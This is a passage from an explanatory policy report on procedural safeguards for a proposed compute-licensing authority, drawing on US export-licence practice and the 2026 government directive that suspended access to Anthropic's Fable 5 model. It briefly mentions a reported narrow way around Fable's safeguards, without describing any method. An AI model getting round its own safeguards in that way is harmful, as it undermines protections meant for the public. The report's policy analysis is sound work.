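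Cautious reviewers may refuse too many requests, because the public would blame them for a disaster but few people would notice a medicine that nobody developed. An agency can also start to treat a low number of approvals as a success. BIS's annual report lists as an achievement that it granted only 16 new licences to blacklisted companies in nine months, after the previous administration had granted more than 2,100. BIS may have been right to grant so few, but the number alone doesn't show that.

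### Political and commercial pressure

An official who can refuse compute can use that power to punish a critic, help a competitor or win concessions in a negotiation. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) reports that export controls are already used in negotiations. BIS extended its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies in September 2025 and suspended the rule a month later, after trade talks with China.

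The US government's directive to Anthropic in June 2026 shows how much discretion officials can have over a single AI company, although it restricted access to trained models rather than compute. On 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards.

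Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols and standards for future models. An authority reviewing a developer's compute request could seek promises in the same way, including some unrelated to the request.

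Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out, since the Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk. But the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026), which is some evidence against this. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, thought the concern about military misuse had a factual basis but called a licence requirement for every foreign person unprecedented. The case is better evidence of poor procedure than of political motive.

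Gold also reports that the warning about Fable came from Amazon, which holds a stake in Anthropic but builds competing models. This doesn't mean Amazon acted for commercial reasons, but a compute authority would sometimes get tips from an applicant's competitors. It would need to confirm them itself before holding up a project.

Officials could misuse a compute review in ways that are harder to notice than the removal of a model already in use. When two Anthropic models disappeared, customers noticed at once, and one customer sued. If an authority left a compute application unanswered, customers would have no product to miss, and the developer might keep silent for fear of annoying the officials who would decide its next request.

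### Testing the procedural safeguards

Published criteria would make it harder to single out one company. Just Security argues that Commerce should explain publicly what threat it saw in Anthropic's models, what would resolve it and whether other models might face the same restrictions. If the criteria were public, people could also spot an unworkable standard sooner. Anthropic argued that the standard behind the directive it received would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied it to every developer. Reviewers would still have to judge how the criteria applied to a new kind of model and keep some test questions secret so that developers couldn't train on them.

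A deadline meant to prevent indefinite waiting needs a consequence for missing it. *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications* already requires the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to resolve an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, but many companies report waiting much longer. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog in Export License* describes a 2026 bill that would direct BIS to decide within 90 days, report to Congress and undergo an audit. The reports and the audit would probably help more than another 90-day limit.

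Automatic approval at the deadline would be dangerous, because an understaffed authority could release compute to a project that nobody had examined. Automatic refusal would penalize the developer for the authority's delay. The authority could instead release a small part of the allocation and send the case to a more senior official. For the protein-design laboratory, that part should be well below 70,000 GPU-hours, or the missed deadline would let the laboratory pass the revoked US order's biological threshold without review. CSIS also recommends letting career staff decide more of the routine cases, which would prevent a backlog with one official.

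The clock on BIS's deadline stops while an applicant answers a question, so an official could delay a decision by continuing to ask. A compute authority could close this loophole by allowing one combined request, restricted to its published criteria, and requiring a senior official to approve any others. Reviewers would still need an exception for new dangers, such as an unexpected result from a pilot run. If the limit were too strict, they might refuse projects they would have approved after one more answer.

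Written reasons for a refusal let the developer correct a mistake or change its plan. They also make it easier to notice when an authority treats two similar projects differently. But full reasons could reveal the dangerous information that the refusal was meant to protect, such as exactly which toxins a model could design and how. The authority could give the developer a general explanation and show the details to an appeal panel with security clearance. The panel should also be able to send back reasons so vague that they would fit any project.

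An appeal does little good if it comes too late or goes to the wrong person. The customer that sued over the Anthropic directive dropped its case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the lawsuit never tested whether the directive was legal. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the directive's legal basis "novel and uncertain". In Anthropic's separate case about the Pentagon label, a court refused to pause the label immediately, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The court considered the financial harm to one company less important than the military's control over its AI suppliers during a conflict.

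For ordinary export licences, the under secretary who runs BIS decides appeals. Transport Topics reports that Kessler, who holds that post, also insisted on being able to veto nearly every licence, so a company could end up appealing to the person who had blocked it. A compute authority would need a separate appeals panel that could decide within a couple of weeks. The panel would correct only wrongful refusals, because developers would not appeal approvals. Letting reviewers appeal approvals they disagreed with would give some protection to the people a dangerous model might harm.

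Public reporting would show whether the authority met its deadlines. The British unit publishes its results every quarter, including the targets it misses. In the United States, an amendment that went to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would require figures on licences approved, denied and returned without action, along with average and median processing times. A compute authority should also publish the age of its undecided applications, because average processing times cover only finished ones. With 20 applications a year, detailed figures could identify the developers, so the authority might have to combine several quarters. The work of reporting could also add delay. In Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025), an attorney predicted longer processing times for applications that a new US law required BIS to include in an annual report. Figures of this kind would not count projects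 that developers gave up before applying.

Small applicants would also need practical help. The authority could provide model answers, pay for the auditor and let applicants check the status of their files online, so that none needed a well-connected law firm. A help line alone might not be enough. BIS answered 35,516 phone and email enquiries in the 2025 financial year, about 4,800 more than the year before, yet only 8% of CSIS's respondents called the agency very responsive. Practical help would save small teams money but wouldn't shorten the queue. It should come from staff who don't judge applications, since an adviser who had helped to write a safety file might be reluctant to reject it.
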